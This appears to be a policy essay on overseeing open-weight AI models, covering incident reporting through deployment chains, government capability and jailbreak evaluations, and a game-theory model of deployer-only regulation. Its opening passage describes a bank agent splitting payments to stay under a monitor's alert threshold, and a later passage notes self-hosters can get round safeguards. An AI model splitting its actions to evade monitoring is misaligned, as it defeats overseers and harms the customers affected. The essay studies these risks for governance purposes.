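Monitoring use takes storage, staff to read the alerts, and a legal basis for keeping the records. François and colleagues suggest running a small, fast filter while people wait for answers and a larger, slower one afterwards. They also explain why checking single requests is not enough. Suppose a bank's AI agent may check balances, save payment details and schedule payments. None of these actions is alarming alone, but the agent could combine them to send three payments of $9,999 at three in the morning without setting off the warning that a single payment of $30,000 would. Whoever monitors the agent has to follow the whole sequence of actions, which the developer of an open-weight model would never see.

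Researchers are strongest at finding faults. With the weights, they can test a model without the developer's permission, examine its internal workings, and repeat a test a year later on the same version. They need processors and time, and sometimes legal protection. For example, François and colleagues report that laws on possessing child abuse images have no clear safe harbour for safety work, which makes it difficult to share the data needed to build and test filters. Researchers may also have more incentive than developers to look for faults. A developer that discovers a kind of misuse it cannot prevent must either hold back its model or release it despite the known risk, so it may prefer not to find out.

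This oversight needs funding, but everyone who runs the model benefits from a published fault report whether they contributed or not. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes this as the familiar problem of maintaining a shared resource. Copying a dataset does not use it up, but documenting and maintaining it takes work that others can benefit from for free. Public grants or a levy on large deployers would be obvious ways to fund oversight.

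To report an incident, a user has to know which model a product uses, and many products do not list it. Deployers know which model they use, but may fear that a report will be used against them in court. American officials had a similar worry in November when they recommended limiting companies' liability for cyber incidents. François and colleagues suggest that volunteers could help vet reports about open models. This might spare a small developer sorting through hundreds of complaints, although volunteers would need enough detail to check a claim without receiving confidential records.

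Open weights help a capable deployer most in correcting faults. It can retrain its copy, or keep an old version that works instead of accepting an update it did not ask for. A small clinic with no engineers gains much less, and would have to pay a software company to do this work.

An organisation's power to sanction misuse depends on having a relationship with the user. A deployer can suspend a customer under its terms of service. A developer can forbid certain uses in its licence, but Partnership on AI points out that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, and that someone would have to fund enforcement.

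Garrido-Merchán draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for generations. These communities tended to have clear rules about who belonged, monitors who answered to the members, and penalties that increased with the seriousness of the offence. Twenty hospitals that shared a model could copy this arrangement. They would know one another, could appoint an auditor, and could warn a careless member before expelling it. People who download a model from a public website are not a community in this sense, because anyone can join without giving a name and nobody can be expelled.

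### A dangerous fault in a hospital

Suppose a developer publishes a language model. A medical software company fine-tunes it to summarise doctors' notes, and a hospital runs the result on its own servers. The hospital lets an outside researcher test the system on invented patients. She finds that it sometimes drops the decimal point from a child's dose, so 2.5 milligrams becomes 25. She then downloads the original model and finds the same fault, so every version descended from it may have the fault too.

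Her report could travel as follows:

1. The hospital switches the system off within the hour. It searches its logs for summaries that mention children's doses and asks doctors to check those patients.
2. The software company warns its other customers. It adds a rule that compares every dose in a summary with the original note, which is quicker than retraining the model.
3. The developer confirms the fault and publishes a corrected model. This does not repair the software company's version, which the company must rebuild from the new weights and test again.
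4. Cloud companies that serve the original model replace it for their customers.
5. The hosting platform puts a warning on the model's page and contacts the owners of derivatives that name the original as their parent.
6. Nobody contacts the clinic that copied the weights from a colleague's hard drive last year, because nobody knows that it has them.

The table puts invented numbers on this, for 1,000 organisations that use an affected copy.

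| Who uses the copy | Organisations | Hear of the fault | Correct it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The software company's other customers | 39 | 39 | 35 |
| Customers of cloud companies | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Users of derivatives that name their parent | 260 | 100 | 50 |
| Users of copies that nobody can trace | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 440 | 386 |

The report gets through wherever there is a contract or an account. In the fourth row, it often reaches only the person who uploaded a derivative, because the platform often cannot contact those who downloaded it. In the fifth, the clinic learns of the fault only if it happens to read about it. In practice, nobody would know how many organisations belonged in that row, so nobody could say what share of copies had been corrected.

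Some gaps in oversight are easy to fill. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which earlier models shaped a new one, even though many developers train on another model's outputs. They propose a "safety card" that would list those earlier models and describe how the developer had tested the new one. A platform could also let people subscribe to safety warnings when they download a model, without asking who they are. Most hospitals would subscribe, since they have strong reasons to want the warnings.

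The law could require the software company to keep a list of its customers, and the hospital to keep logs and assign someone to read fault reports. It could require the developer to publish a contact address and pass on warnings. Each could comply without controlling anyone else's copy of the model. The European rules on modified models would not impose these duties by themselves, because an ordinary fine-tuning project is far too small to make the software company a model provider.

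If the model had been hosted, one correction would have reached all 1,000 organisations on the same day. But the researcher could not have checked the original weights, and the hospital would have had to wait for the provider to accept that there was a fault. For an accidental error like this one, open weights make it more likely that someone will find and repair the fault, but less likely that the repair will reach everybody.

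### Evidence from independent tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the best evidence that outsiders can examine open models thoroughly. It has evaluated Chinese open-weight models at least five times and can work quickly. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot released that model on 6 November 2025 and CAISI evaluated it the same month. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) followed on 1 May.

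The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 in 2026 show how detailed such work can be. TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are harder, so K3 is probably further behind the American models than these averages suggest. The two agencies concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial network access. NIST also gives K3 a score of 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed that test, so the governments were relying on academic work.

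These results give a deployer with a small, neglected network a more urgent reason to repair it. They also support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since the danger depends on the state of the target as well as on the model.

The evaluations are weaker evidence for independent oversight in general. The Center is a government body with expensive hardware, and few university groups could repeat all its tests. It is independent of the developers but not of the American government, which wants American models to win. When it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, the NIST announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". Cost and adoption have little to do with whether a model is safe. The measurements may still be accurate, but a hospital choosing a model would be wise to look for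 tests by a group with less stake in the result.

Evaluators also have little power to act on what they find. Just Security notes that NIST can issue testing guidelines but cannot make them binding. The Center found GLM-5.2 harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but NIST adds that people who run such a model themselves can still get round its safeguards. Evaluators can find and report a weakness, but deployers have to correct it, and courts, platforms or other regulators have to deal with anyone who exploits it.

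### When duties on deployers alone reduce safety

A legislator might read all this and put every duty on deployers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that this can leave products less safe than no regulation at all. Their model has a regulator, a developer that makes a general-purpose model, and a deployer that adapts it for a particular market. They act in order:

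1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both.
2. The two firms agree how to divide the product's revenue.
3. The developer decides how safe to make the general model, and pays for it.
4. The deployer decides how much safety to add, and pays for that.
5. The firms share the revenue.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, a safer product earns more, but each further improvement costs more than the last. If the firms split the revenue equally and the remaining constants are all 1, then

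developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the developer provides)²

deployer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the deployer adds)²

The table gives the results of these formulas under four rules. The last is an example from the paper.

| Rule | Developer provides | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
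| Deployer must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Deployer must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each firm contributes 0.25, giving a total safety level of 0.5. Requiring the deployer to ensure a level of at least 0.4 makes the product a fifth less safe. The developer now knows that if it does nothing, the deployer will reach 0.4 alone, because a profit of 0.04 is better than none. The developer therefore contributes nothing, saves its costs and earns slightly more. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the deployer reduces safety. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one makes the product safer, although the developer takes nearly all the profit.

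Under the last rule, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did without regulation, because the law gives each firm a reason to trust the other. A simple promise would not have been enough. Once the developer had done its share, the deployer would have saved money by adding less safety than it had agreed to, and the developer would have known this beforehand.

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any division of revenue that gives both firms a share, some weak rule for deployers will backfire. The proof assumes that safety is the only quality that matters and that costs rise in the way described. They also simulated a developer with three deployers, where the firms cared about performance as well as safety. Setting a minimum safety level for the deployers alone lowered safety in two of the three products.

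This is a warning about incentives, and nobody has measured the effect in a real market. Laufer says so in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, where he compares such a rule to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The simple formulas also leave out the possibility that a large supplier might keep its standards up to protect its reputation.

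The theorem assumes that the developer and deployer share the revenue, but a developer that publishes a model under Apache 2.0 usually gets nothing from a hospital that runs it. Under the formulas, a developer with no revenue share has no financial reason to provide any safety, so a rule for deployers cannot make it provide less. The theorem therefore fits best for hosted models and for open-weight models whose developers charge for licences or support.

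The same formulas suggest that a developer that earns nothing from a free release would take a loss from any costly duty, and so would not release the model. The expense would exclude such developers in practice, even if the duty involved no control over other people's copies. Real developers have other reasons to publish, such as attracting customers to their paid services or selling chips, so many would accept some expense, though a volunteer might not. This supports exempting small developers from expensive tests, but not excusing a company like Meta, which can pay for them and knows things about its model that no hospital could find out alone.

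### The user who means harm

The obvious objection to placing duties on deployers is that malicious users will not comply. Someone who downloads a model to hack companies is its deployer, so the duty would rely on him to prevent his own crime. He will not keep logs for the police, subscribe to safety warnings or report his own incidents.

Supporters of open-weight release can reply that other people still have chances to stop an attacker who uses an open model from doing most kinds of harm. His phishing emails have to get past a scanner, his stolen money has to pass through a bank, and a platform may remove the altered model he wants before he finds it. After the attack, investigators can look for him as they would for any other criminal. These defences also work against attackers who use a hosted model or no AI at all, whom a rule about open weights would not affect.

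This is a good reply for phishing and a fair one for many other crimes, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences impose a great cost on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of that cost, but know of no legal way to make them do so. The cost also falls unevenly, because small, poorly defended networks often belong to people who cannot afford a security team.

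The reply fails when defences cannot be ready in time, as with a new virus. Careful oversight by every honest deployer would not stop someone who wanted to start an epidemic, so the developer still has to find that danger before it publishes the weights.
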